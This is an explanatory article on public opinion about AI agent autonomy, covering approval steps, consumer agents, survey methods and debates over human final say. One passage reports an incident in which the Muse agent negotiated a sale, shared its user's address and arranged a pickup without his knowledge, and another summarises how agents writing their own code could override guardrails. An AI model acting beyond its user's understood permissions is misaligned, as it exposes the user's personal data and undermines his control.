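# What the public wants from AI autonomy, and how those preferences are shifting

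## What it means for AI to act on its own, and how opinion about it is measured

An AI agent is a software system that plans and carries out several steps, such as buying, booking or sending messages, to reach a goal a user has given it. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent takes some actions itself, so its designers and users have to decide how much it may do before a person must approve. Pollsters, psychologists and companies now ask the public where to set that limit, often using the single word "autonomy" for several arrangements that people may feel quite differently about.

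### One flight, five agents

Suppose a storm grounds a traveller's flight to Lisbon, where she has a meeting the next day, and she tells an agent to rebook it. The agent could respond in several ways.

| The agent... | What happens | Who agrees to the booking beforehand | Who chose the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| suggests | It lists three later flights and she books one herself | The traveller | The traveller |
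| prepares and waits | It fills in the booking and stops before payment | The traveller | The traveller |
| acts and reports | It buys a seat on the 18:40 and sends her a message | Nobody | The traveller |
| acts silently | It buys the seat and she finds out when she checks her email | Nobody | The traveller |
| drops the trip | It judges the meeting not worth the fare and cancels everything | Nobody | The agent |

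An AI agent acts without approval when it carries out a step towards a goal that a person set, without that person confirming the step first. For example, an agent asked to arrange a trip acts without approval if it buys a seat on the 18:40 without checking with the traveller, even if it tells her afterwards. She might have preferred the 21:10, but the agent is still choosing how to do what she asked. An agent that decides on its own to cancel the trip is setting its own goals, because it is choosing what to pursue rather than how to pursue what a person has asked for.

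The border between the two is not perfectly sharp, because one goal can serve a larger one. An agent that buys a train ticket has departed from the instruction if the traveller said "rebook my flight", but has only chosen a different means if she said "get me to Lisbon by noon". *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws a similar line, treating the ability to generate and refine goals, beyond executing external instructions, as a key aspect of autonomy. It describes recent agents as still dependent on external instructions.

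Researchers do not always separate the two senses. The experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) vary how self-directed an AI is, and the paper defines self-directedness to include freedom from outside control as well as the generation of goals and means. That definition is reasonable for studying who caused a harm, but it would be a problem in a study of what people will accept, because a participant who dislikes the more "autonomous" AI might be reacting to the lack of approval or to the AI setting its own goal.

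Doing the work is also different from having the final say, which is the power to make or overrule the decision that takes effect. An agent that prepares a booking and then waits does nearly all the work, including searching, comparing fares and typing in the passport number. The traveller still makes the decision, by pressing one button. This is an approval step, a point where the agent cannot continue until a person confirms. Bounded delegation means handing over most of a task while keeping the power to approve, choose or override at chosen points.

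When an agent acts first and reports afterwards, whether the user has the final say depends on details outside the agent. A traveller can still overrule a booking that evening, for example, only if the ticket is refundable. Requiring approval first may not give the user control either, since someone who taps "allow" forty times a day without reading isn't making a decision. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) lists as an open problem how to stop users from disengaging and giving meaningless approvals.

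*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines autonomy entirely by whether an agent's owner retains authority over its goals. An agent that runs unaided still counts as delegated as long as its owner can revoke or override its goals. If the owner wrote the goals at the outset and then gave up all authority over them, the agent counts as autonomous, even though it never chose a goal. Most people don't use the word this way, but the definition shows that setting goals can be separate from having the final say. For example, an agent could propose, unasked, that the traveller skip Lisbon, and then leave the decision to her.

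Engineers have graded these arrangements for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for machines that people steer remotely under the sea. Current scales for AI agents differ in what they grade: *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sorts them into scales of task performance, of the agent's role and of the user's role. Feng and colleagues grade by the user's role, which shrinks over five levels:

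- an operator directs every action;
- a collaborator plans and works alongside the agent;
- a consultant supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads;
- an approver steps in only for failures or risky actions;
- an observer can do no more than monitor.

The traveller whose agent acts and reports is close to an observer. If it acts silently, she is hardly even that.

"Fully autonomous" is the phrase that needs the most care, because specialists use it to mean different things. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, apply it to systems that can write and run their own code beyond preset constraints. The system they sketch still starts from a user's request, so their use of the phrase doesn't specify who picks the goal. For Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, full autonomy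 entails that the principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts, loses control. They also observe that the field has no standard way to measure autonomy. Survey respondents who see the phrase without an explanation therefore have to guess what it means.

### What consumer agents do now

Until recently, most people who were asked about letting an AI book a flight had to imagine a product they had never seen. That changed in September 2026, when Meta and OpenAI each launched a personal agent for ordinary users.

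Meta's agent, Muse, reached the US market first, with a free tier. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it can send email, book travel, fill in forms and negotiate for its user, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. It stops for approval before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. According to Constantin's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (2026), these approvals are handled by Sentinel, a separate program between Muse and the internet that lets low-risk tasks through and asks the user before anything consequential. Muse also keeps a record of every action for the user to inspect.

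OpenAI's Dots are agents in ChatGPT that can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). The same article reports that on 2 December OpenAI extended access from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan. Each Dot has its own computer in the cloud, and users can give it a standing task, such as watching an internet bill and looking for a better deal if the price rises. In the United States, a Dot can go through an online checkout, but the user still approves every purchase (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, users set the goal, choose what the Dot may do alone and can pause it at any time.

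OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes settings for connected apps that are similar to the ladder in the flight example. Under "always ask", ChatGPT needs permission even to read the airline's email. Under "allow read actions", it can find the grounded flight but must ask before changing anything. Under "allow low-risk actions", it can take minor steps without asking, but riskier ones may need confirmation or be refused. OpenAI gives purchases and outgoing messages as examples of actions that can require extra review. "Allow all actions" removes the additional prompts. The standard account-wide menu omits this option, though a user may find it for a single app or account.

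Neither product would cancel the Lisbon trip on its own judgment if it works as described, but both take some initiative. Muse makes suggestions that nobody requested. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that notices a price cut on a television its user bought weeks earlier, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. The user never asked for the refund, so the agent has in a small way found something new to pursue, but the refund serves a wish the user plausibly has (to save money), and the agent needs approval before requesting it.

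Real use is already less clear-cut than the descriptions. Weeks after the launch, a Muse user named Matt Robb posted screenshots of a sale the agent had handled for him on Facebook Marketplace. It had negotiated with a buyer, agreed a price, shared his address and arranged a pickup, and Robb had not realised that anyone was coming. Sood (2026) notes in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that Meta was investigating and that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used ones that Robb had already granted. If he had already granted them, Robb had formally approved the agent's actions, but from his perspective it still acted silently.

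### How researchers measure opinion

Evidence on what people want from such systems comes from half a dozen kinds of study, which differ considerably in what they can establish.

A random-sample poll gives every member of a population a known chance of selection, usually through telephone numbers or postal addresses. It is the best tool for estimating what share of a country would give a particular answer. A poll's margin of error is the range on either side of its figure that would include the true figure in 95 of 100 repeated samples, if chance in who was selected were the only source of error. For a simple random sample of 1,000 people, the margin is about three percentage points. It does not account for people who refuse to take part, or for question wording, which can change answers by more than that.

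Opt-in panels are pools of volunteers for online surveys. The polling company weights their answers so that the sample resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education. Panels are cheap and fast, and many commercial polls and academic experiments rely on them. Weighting cannot correct for whatever made these people sign up, which is a concern for questions about AI because someone who fills in online surveys for small rewards is probably more at ease with software than others of the same age and education. A margin of error reported for an opt-in poll assumes that the weights have removed this difference. Panels are more reliable for tracking change, provided the company puts the same question to a similar panel each time, because much of the bias then stays constant.

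Reader polls are even less representative, since anyone who sees the question may answer and nobody weights the results. The website Android Authority asked its readers whether they would give a language model full access to their computer. Horne (2026), in *Survey reveals where most of you draw the line*, reports that 43% refused on security grounds and another 27% were not interested, while about a quarter would agree if the access were properly secured. The poll was part of the site's coverage of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and that coverage also explained how attackers might use such access against the owner. Most of the votes date from February, though the site published the results in September. The figures give a fair idea of what worries people who follow the subject, but they are a poor guide to public opinion.

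Meyers (2026), in *85% Reject an AI Boss*, collects seven polls from the technology newsletter Daily Tech Insider and states that they are voluntary and unscientific, with a different group answering each time. In one, 72.8% wanted an agent on their work computer to offer suggestions only, 23.7% would let it use selected folders and apps with full logs, and 3.5% would give it broad access and require approval only for sensitive actions. The least popular option is roughly how Muse operates, but a random-sample poll would be needed to tell whether this mismatch extends beyond the newsletter's readers. The two methods sometimes produce similar results. In the newsletter's poll, 85.4% of readers would not work for an AI boss, and in a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,397 US adults, 80% were unwilling to work under an AI supervisor. Only the Quinnipiac figure can be generalized to American adults,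 because Quinnipiac recruits by dialling numbers at random.

Companies also commission surveys of consumers or professionals, often in markets where they sell. The sponsor chooses the questions and respondents and decides which results to publish. Meyers reports that G2, a software marketplace, interviewed 121 business professionals and found that 74% wanted humans to make the final decisions in AI-assisted strategy and oversight. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about eight points. Commissioned surveys are still worth reading because they tend to cover specific purchases and permissions that academic pollsters leave out.

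None of these surveys can show why people answer as they do, so researchers also run experiments. In a vignette experiment, participants read a short story in which one detail varies at random. Half might read that the agent bought the Lisbon ticket and then told the traveller, and half that it asked her first. Chance alone decides who reads which version, so a reliable difference in their ratings must come from that detail. A conjoint experiment varies many details at once. Participants choose repeatedly between two agents whose spending limit, error rate, price and approval step all change at random, and the researcher calculates how much each feature affects the choice. This can reveal, for instance, whether people value an approval step as much as halving the error rate. The choices are hypothetical, and the participants often come from opt-in panels. Using volunteers distorts a comparison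 between versions less than an estimate of how many people in a country agree, unless volunteers also respond differently from other people to the detail that varies.

Experimenters often report the gap between two groups as Cohen's d, the difference between the group averages divided by their pooled standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual ratings spread). To take invented numbers, suppose 200 people read that a human travel agent rebooked the flight without asking, and another 200 read that an AI agent did so. Both groups rate the conduct from 1 to 7. The human averages 5.2 with a standard deviation of 1.4, and the AI averages 4.6 with a standard deviation of 1.6. With groups of equal size, the calculation is:

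pooled standard deviation = √((1.4² + 1.6²) / 2) ≈ 1.5

d = (4.6 − 5.2) / 1.5 = −0.4

The negative sign means that people liked the AI less than the human. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. At −0.4, the two sets of ratings overlap heavily. If they follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the human is higher than a randomly chosen rating of the AI about 61 times in 100. The value of d does not show whether people found the conduct acceptable. Both averages here are above the scale's midpoint of 4, so these imaginary participants mostly tolerated an AI that rebooked without asking, though they tolerated a human doing it somewhat more.

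Algorithm aversion is preferring a human's judgment to an algorithm's, even when the algorithm does as well or better. Algorithm appreciation is giving more weight to an algorithm's judgment than to a human's. Psychologists have found both in experiments, which is one reason to look across many studies.

A meta-analysis converts the results of many experiments to a common measure such as d and averages them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. It can also compare groups of studies, such as those in which the AI only gives advice and those in which it carries out the action. These comparisons are weaker evidence than those within a single experiment because nobody assigned the studies to groups at random. The studies of AI that acts may also be newer, for example, or come from different countries. Studies that found no effect may be missing because they were never published. The average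 can also mislead if the tasks differ enough. Five experiments with a d of +0.5 and five equally precise ones with a d of −0.5 average out at zero, although people were not indifferent in any of the ten.

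## Four views of what the public wants

Researchers, consultants and philosophers have drawn four main conclusions from the evidence on AI autonomy. On the final-say view, people want humans to make the decisions that take effect, and limits on AI should guarantee this. On the familiarity view, people are reluctant mainly because autonomous AI is new to them, and will relax as they use it. On the bounded-delegation view, people want to hand over much of the work but keep certain decisions, which differ from task to task. Sceptics doubt that poll answers are stable enough to set limits on AI, or that they are the right sort of reason for doing so. Few people hold any of these views in a pure form, and some of the researchers below support parts of two.

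### Humans should keep the final say

Most US adults have used an AI tool, but fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision, unsupervised, on matters such as hiring, loans or parole. These figures come from the 2026 wave of the National AI Opinion Monitor, a series of surveys led by researchers at Rutgers University. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, says people are fairly comfortable with a role for AI, "just not letting it make the final call". A majority also favoured strict regulation.

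Other pollsters report similar preferences. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), about four in five Americans wanted both a human and an AI to read medical scans, even if the AI were proven more accurate. A polling memo from ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank, reports that nearly the same share of people want a human to make the final decision before any use of lethal force.

The argument from these polls is that most people want a human to make consequential decisions, even where an AI would be more accurate. Better technology will therefore not change this preference. Individuals also cannot secure a human decision-maker on their own, since a job applicant, for example, has no say in how an employer screens applications. If institutions ought to respect what people want in such matters, the law should require a human decision-maker.

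The premise about accuracy is weaker than it looks. Someone who wants two readers for a scan has not said whose reading should prevail if they disagree. In the ITIF memo, three-quarters of respondents also say that AI is "not yet reliable enough" for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight, an objection that would no longer apply if AI became reliable enough.

Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue for human control because of the risks of autonomy, and they don't rely on polls. They sort AI systems into five levels by how much the model controls what a program does. At the lowest level, the model processes text and has no effect on what the program does next. A router chooses between paths that a developer wrote, and a tool-calling system picks a function and supplies its inputs. A multi-step agent decides which functions to run, when to run them and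 whether to continue, but people still decide which functions exist. At the top level, a fully autonomous agent writes its own code, so it isn't limited to a fixed list of actions.

They then gathered what companies, researchers and journalists had written about agents, identified fourteen values at stake (privacy, efficiency and safety among them) and considered what happens to each as autonomy rises. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

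1. The models inside agents make mistakes, and errors can build on one another when an agent takes many steps.
2. People lose some control at each higher level. Up to the fourth, developers can contain damage by controlling the code an agent can reach, for example by blocking contact with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code could open breaches that no developer foresaw, or override a guardrail.
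3. The possible harms include deaths, and people who trust an unsafe system too much make further harm more likely.
4. Semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control, offer a better balance of benefit and risk.
5. Developers should therefore not build fully autonomous agents.

Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the warning systems and discovered the error.

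Mitchell and colleagues also respond to people who want fully autonomous AI. Some researchers hope to learn about human intelligence from it or use it to offset human irrationality. Others expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, to be fully autonomous and to help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues argue that if anyone builds such a system, people should keep some control over it.

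The paper's survey of values identifies which risks grow with autonomy but does not measure them, and several benefits grow too, including efficiency and help for disabled users. The claim that there is "no clear benefit of fully autonomous AI agents" therefore depends on the fourth premise, that semi-autonomous systems would capture nearly all of those benefits. The missile alarm is good evidence for human checks where a mistake would be catastrophic, but it provides little evidence for requiring them when an agent rebooks a flight.

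The ban that Mitchell and colleagues propose would also not address much of what worries poll respondents. An agent that buys a ticket without asking may be using only functions that its developers supplied. That would make it a multi-step agent, which the ban would allow, so requiring the traveller's approval before the purchase would need a different argument.

### Reluctance fades with use

The consulting firm EY surveyed more than 18,000 people in 23 markets and concluded nearly the opposite. EY's *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026) argues that what people do with AI is a better guide to the future than the fears they express. About one in six respondents said they had let AI act for them without human intervention in the previous six months.

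According to EY, people first delegate small tasks such as route planning, where they can easily check or override the result. Good experiences with these tasks make them more willing to delegate more. Early adopters then change everyone's sense of what is normal, and "what once seemed radical can become routine almost overnight". EY concludes that businesses should stop asking whether people will accept autonomous AI and ask how quickly acceptance will spread.

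Seven in ten of EY's respondents consider human oversight essential, which EY interprets as a desire for agency, not a rejection of AI. "People don't resist autonomy, they resist losing control," says Peter Neufeld, one of its design specialists, who recommends widening an agent's permissions gradually as users gain confidence. Many approval steps could eventually disappear under this approach, but users would keep the power to override the agent.

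EY advises companies on adopting AI, so it has a commercial interest in this forecast. Its evidence about behaviour also relies partly on respondents' reports of their own use. People are more willing to delegate to AI in the countries where they use it most, which EY attributes largely to experience. But it could also be that people who already trusted AI started using it sooner.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) offer more cautious support in *Not all AI is created equal*. Their meta-analysis of two decades of experiments found that consumers' aversion to AI had weakened, and that in the most recent years they judged its competence almost neutrally. Aversion was also smaller in more realistic studies, which is one reason they call it "often an artifact of how researchers study it". If they are right, some of the reluctance that pollsters record would disappear once people used a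 real product.

The decline in resistance over the years fits the familiarity view, but AI also improved over that period, and people may have noticed. Resistance has not faded evenly. Esade, Valenzuela's business school, describes the study in *Not all AI is created equal*. The article reports that reactions remain most negative in high-stakes fields such as transport and law, and that trust rises considerably when people feel able to override the AI or opt out. The finding about trust fits the bounded-delegation view at least as well as the familiarity view.

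Recent American surveys are harder to reconcile with the idea that people become more comfortable with AI by using it. Gallup (2026) reports that Americans' attitudes towards AI became less favourable in 2026 after improving for two years. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with 50% of all adults. Ognyanova suggests that use is rising partly because others expect people to use AI. Nearly a third of employed respondents said their job required it.

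A defender of the familiarity view could reply that worry about AI in general is a poor predictor of whether someone will let an agent book a table. A better test would be to follow people who have used an agent and see whether they let it do more the next time.

### People want to delegate within bounds

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) begins with an imaginary user called Maya. Before finishing her coffee, she approves four things her agent has prepared, including a reply to her landlord and a cheaper flight to her sister's wedding. But she hesitates when the same agent offers to write up her therapy journal, adjust her blood-pressure medication and negotiate her pay.

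Wheeler and colleagues asked 289 US adults with experience of AI about tasks in nine areas of life. They conclude that a single scale running from "the human does it" to "the AI does it" cannot describe the answers. They distinguish execution (how much of the task the AI performs), collaboration (how far the person stays involved), leadership (how much the AI directs the work) and authority (whether a person can approve, review or override what it does). The case for what they call "bounded autonomy" is this:

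1. The same respondents wanted AI to do much more of some tasks than of others. Travel and communication ranked highest, and mental health lowest.
2. People can hand over work without handing over authority. One participant wanted the AI to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes".
3. Some activities are worth doing for their own sake, so people may keep them however capable agents become. Respondents who feared that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted less of it.
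4. Designers should therefore let users set boundaries for each task, with approval steps before the actions that matter most.

The evidence about authority is weaker than the rest. Of the written answers that the researchers could classify, only 8.8% explicitly kept review, approval or the final decision for a person, while 48% asked the AI to carry out the task. Some respondents may have taken approval for granted, since the question was about how the AI should do the task and did not mention approval. The question also went only to people who wanted at least a little AI involvement.

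People prefer an AI to a human only if they think that the AI is more capable and that the task does not call for attention to their individual circumstances, according to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025). Jackson Lu of MIT and his colleagues proposed this rule and tested it in a meta-analysis of 163 studies. Fraud detection meets both conditions, but therapy and job interviews do not, because people want someone who can see what is particular about them.

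This rule predicts a choice between an AI and a human, so it does not cover cases where an agent does the work and a person approves it. It can suggest which tasks people will want to protect, while Wheeler and colleagues describe how those tasks might be protected. Lu's conditions also depend on how people perceive AI. The rule implies that people would accept AI even for therapy if they came to see it as both more capable and more attentive to them as individuals, much as the familiarity view would predict.

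Anyone drawing boundaries this way would also need to know which features of an AI matter, and the two meta-analyses' findings conflict on at least one. Zehnle and colleagues found that people reacted most negatively to robots, whereas Lu and colleagues found that people's preference for AI was stronger with robots than with algorithms that have no body.

### Polls cannot settle the matter

Sceptics raise two independent objections. Some think many people have no settled opinion for a poll to record, and others think even a settled opinion is a poor basis for a rule.

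The classic evidence of unsettled opinion comes from the political scientist Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). Interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions several times over four years, usually about two years apart. On a typical question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the ten expected by chance.

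The third round of interviews suggested that these people had not been changing their minds. If opinions drift gradually, an answer from two years ago should predict today's answer better than one from four years ago. Converse found that both predicted it about equally well. He argued that the most plausible explanation was that some people had a firm opinion that never changed, while the rest answered more or less at random. This model almost perfectly fitted the answers to a question about the roles of government and private business in housing and electricity. It fitted other questions less well, and for those Converse allowed that a small group had genuinely changed sides.

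Some simple arithmetic illustrates how small the firm group might be. Suppose that a share s of people always give the same answer and everyone else tosses a coin. The proportion who take the same side in two interviews is then:

s + (1 − s) / 2

Setting this equal to 13/20 gives s = 0.3, so seven people in ten would be guessing. A third interview would not identify all of them, because a quarter would give the same answer three times by luck. These people, 17.5% of the whole sample, would look as steady as those with real convictions.

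Converse concluded that large portions of the electorate "do not have meaningful beliefs" even on issues that politicians had fought over for years. He called such unstable views "non-attitudes" in a 1970 essay, according to the biographical article *Philip Converse*. Badly written questions could also have produced unstable answers, so he looked separately at people who had shown an interest in a subject elsewhere in their interviews. Their answers to the same questions were much steadier. He took this to mean that the public consists of many small "issue publics", each with real opinions on a few subjects.

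People seem likely to have non-attitudes about the approval settings of a product launched in September 2026. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a report from a research centre on AI governance, describes AI as "a varied and shifting concept", so two respondents may have quite different systems in mind. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) examines survey methods through a critical review of 44 papers that polled the public about AI and a pilot survey in six countries. GovAI still thinks public opinion should help to guide policy.

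Survey totals can stay steady while individuals change their opinions, because shifts in opposite directions can cancel out. In the Rutgers surveys, overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest barely moved between 2024 and 2026, while Democrats and Republicans swapped places as the more confident party.

Converse's own results suggest that the problem is smaller for some questions, since people answered more consistently about matters close to their lives, such as jobs, than about remote ones, such as foreign aid. Whether an agent may spend one's own money is more like the question about jobs. In *Belief systems today*, a review of the research after Converse, Kinder (2006) also argues that scholars should pay at least as much attention to attitudes that people hold with conviction.

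The ethical objection became prominent in a dispute about self-driving cars. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) collected tens of millions of decisions through a website that asked visitors whom a car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Visitors tended to spare the young over the old, and people of higher social status over those of lower status.

The philosopher Jaques (2019) argues in *Why the moral machine is a monster* that people's stated preferences do not show what they should prefer. Jaques's deeper objection is that a choice about one crash hides the effects of a general rule, because "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy". If every car swerved away from children and towards old people, a trip to the supermarket would become deadly for the elderly. Jaques does not discuss AI agents, but the same reasoning applies to them. A traveller who wants to approve one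 flight may not have considered what would happen if every agent had to ask about every step and people stopped reading the requests.

Other critics were blunter. In *The Immoral Machine*, Harris (2019) calls the idea of finding out what the public prefers and programming cars to match "outrageous in the extreme". Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) titled their letter to *Nature* "'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking". But Awad and colleagues had been more careful than these replies imply. They offered the strongest preferences as "building blocks for discussions" and allowed that policymakers might reject them.

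*Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) reports an experiment that gave both kinds of sceptics some support. When participants had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose women. In a group that could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9% chose equal treatment. Awad and colleagues replied that the two methods might measure the same stable preferences differently, or might bring out "fragmented, inconsistent preferences" that have not yet settled.

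Awad and colleagues also had evidence that preferences were stable. More than half a million visitors to their website had later used sliders to state how much each factor should count, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Only the preference for high-status people clearly disappeared. But each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier choices, which may have kept the answers close to those choices.

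In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) take a middle position. They agree that majorities can be prejudiced and that wording can sway moral judgements. But they point out that philosophers are open to the same influences and do not agree on a theory that could replace public opinion. They also argue that in a democracy, public support counts in a policy's favour, though it can be outweighed. They would therefore treat public opinion as one input to deliberation and disregard preferences that rest on prejudice.

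Participants in the Moral Machine experiment chose which strangers should die. An approval setting mostly affects the user's own money and time, so the user's wishes seem a much better reason for a limit there. Those wishes count for less when an agent's actions also affect other people, such as the buyer in an online sale.

### Where the four views part

Holders of the four views disagree, or would have to take different positions, on these questions:

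- When AI decides about people, do they want a human to make the final decision, or do they want no AI involved at all?
- When an agent acts on a person's behalf, which steps does that person want to approve first?
- Would people still object to autonomous AI if it did the job better than a human?
- Does willingness to let an agent choose the means extend to letting it choose the goal?
- Do people in different countries and cultures want the same limits?
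- Does tolerance grow as people use AI, or can it also fall?
- Do people give the same answers when the wording changes, and do they behave accordingly when they use a real agent?
- Which limits on deployed agents, if any, can such preferences justify?

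## When AI decides about people

A traveller who dislikes how her AI agent books flights can change its settings or stop using it, but a job applicant has no such choice about an employer's AI and may not know it is being used. Recent surveys suggest that many people in the applicant's position would rather keep AI out of the decision altogether, whereas the final-say view implies that they would accept its help as long as a human makes the decision.

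### Assisting, deciding or staying out

In July 2026 the Rutgers researchers asked 5,154 US adults about five decisions: hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. For each decision, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision unsupervised, and 45% to 54% would not use AI at all. For hiring, 34% would accept AI as an assistant to a human decision-maker, compared with 26% for parole.

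At least 79% want a human to make hiring decisions, and at least 71% want a human to decide on parole. These majorities combine people who would bar AI from the decision with people who would let it assist. If a manager chose from an AI's ranking of all the applicants, that would satisfy only those who would let AI assist, who are the smaller group. Even they might object if the AI rejected 190 of 200 applicants before the manager looked at any, because the AI would then have had the final say over most of them.

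The respondents came from an opt-in panel, so resistance in the whole population could be even stronger. They agreed most about disclosure. About three-quarters said that employers, companies and schools should tell people when AI evaluates or makes decisions about them, and fewer than 6% disagreed.

In June 2026, the polling company YouGov asked 1,126 US citizens from its opt-in panel what they would let AI do without any human review or oversight. Fifty-five percent said they definitely would not let it decide whether they got a job, and the same share definitely would not let it represent them in a legal dispute. A quarter said they definitely or probably would let it decide on their mortgage or loan, far more than in the Rutgers survey.

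Among workers, 61% definitely would not let AI decide whether they or a coworker lost their job. That figure was 49% for decisions about a raise or promotion, 43% for monitoring their productivity and reporting to their manager, 42% for evaluating their performance, and 31% for assigning tasks and setting schedules. Resistance was weakest where a mistake is easiest to fix, since a bad shift is easier to swap than a layoff is to undo. Similarly, 58% of parents definitely would not let AI decide on their child's medical treatment, but 39% were at least probably willing to let it grade schoolwork and tests, and 40% to let it teach core subjects.

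People who use AI every day gave very different answers from people who never do. The table shows the share of each group who would definitely or probably let AI do a task.

| Task | Who answered | Daily users | People who never use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign their tasks and set their schedule | Workers | 69% | 14% |
| Evaluate their job performance | Workers | 59% | 8% |
| Monitor their productivity and report to their manager | Workers | 55% | 18% |
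| Monitor their child's phone and messages | Parents | 71% | 17% |
| Teach their child core school subjects | Parents | 69% | 14% |
| Negotiate the price of a major purchase | All adults | 52% | 8% |
| Choose the news they see | All adults | 47% | 4% |

These gaps of 37 to 55 points are too large to be explained by sampling error. They are what the familiarity view would predict, though here too people may have started using AI because they already trusted it. Daily use may also be the wrong kind of experience. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft emails is in charge of it and can ignore a bad draft. An employee whom an AI evaluates doesn't have that control, and most daily users have probably had much less experience of being evaluated by one.

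### A right to deal with a human

Whether people used AI mattered much less in another survey. Johns Hopkins University's *Even People Who Trust AI Want Rules for It* reports that over seven in ten Americans want the right to deal with a person instead of an AI in medicine, law, education and government. People across party lines supported the proposal, as did both novices and regular users of AI. Newswav's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* reports that the researchers surveyed 2,122 adults and asked about a legal right. Christopher Honey, one of the researchers, said daily users' support for regulation had surprised the team.

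The two results are compatible. A worker might be happy for AI to plan the week's shifts but still want to speak to a person if it schedules her to work on the day of a funeral. If many people think this way, using AI makes them more willing to let it decide routine matters, but no more willing to accept its decisions without a person to turn to.

A right to interact with a human is also a weaker demand than a ban, because people who don't mind the AI don't have to use the right. But it might not satisfy those who do mind. A benefits office could employ someone to explain by telephone that the computer has refused a claim, without giving that person the power to overrule the decision. Support might also fall if asking for a human meant waiting several weeks longer, a delay that is easy to overlook when answering a survey.

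### Trust and control in tax, welfare and bail

In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) ran an experiment to test which facts about an AI system make people object to its use in three areas of British government: tax administration, welfare benefits and assessing the risk of releasing a defendant on bail.

They based the experiment on principal-agent theory, which studies what can go wrong when one party (the principal) hands a task to another (the agent) that it cannot fully monitor. They treated the public as the principal and the government's AI as the agent, and identified three dangers. It may be impossible to tell how the AI reached a decision (assessability), the government may lose the human expertise it would need to manage without AI (dependency), and people may have no effective way to challenge what the AI decides (contestability).

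The researchers recruited 1,201 people in the UK through Prolific, an online panel. Each participant read one description for each of the three areas, and the button to continue stayed off for 30 seconds so that nobody could skip the text. Chance determined which of five versions they read:

- human officials do the work, as they do now;
- AI does the work and brings benefits such as greater efficiency;
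- AI brings the same benefits, but the government may become too dependent on it;
- AI brings the same benefits, but people may not be able to contest its decisions fully;
- AI brings the same benefits, but its workings are opaque and raise privacy concerns.

After each description, participants rated their trust in government and how much they felt they were losing control. They also said whether the state should use more AI, less, or about the same amount.

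Reading only about the benefits raised average trust in the government from 3.21 to 3.71, compared with reading the version about human officials. It also raised the feeling of losing control from 4.14 to 4.50 on a seven-point scale, or about a quarter of a standard deviation.

The wording of the questions helps explain how this could happen. One of the two statements about trust was that the government can be trusted "to make quick and good decisions", and a description of AI making government more efficient gives people a direct reason to agree. The statements about control concerned losing control over the government's important decisions, and "anonymous forces" making decisions that affect one's life. A claimant who gets her housing benefit in two days instead of six weeks may think the office is doing a better job and still not know who, if anyone, decided her case.

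Willingness to delegate is harder to interpret. The share wanting the state to use more AI was 45.4% among those who read about human officials and 23% among those who read about AI's benefits. Wuttke and colleagues suggest that the AI use described had largely met the demand. Someone who wants AI in tax offices, and has just read about a tax office that uses it, can reasonably answer that the current level is right. The lower share is therefore compatible with approval of the AI described and with higher trust in the government using it.

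The three warnings had much clearer effects. Each lowered trust below its level in the human version, even though participants had also read about the benefits. The sense of losing control rose to between 5.36 and 5.43, an effect more than three times as large as that of the benefits alone. After reading a warning, between 65.6% and 70.5% of participants wanted less AI. The researchers fear a "failure by success", in which efficient AI systems win support at first, governments use them more widely, and people then notice what they have lost.

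That forecast goes somewhat beyond the experiment, since reading a paragraph about a danger is quite different from living with an AI system for ten years. In that time, a government might add an appeals process, or people might get used to the system. The comparison was also uneven, because nobody read a warning about human officials, who can also be opaque and hard to challenge. The results show that people dislike AI more when they learn they may be unable to contest its decisions, but they don't show that people would dislike an equally unaccountable human less.

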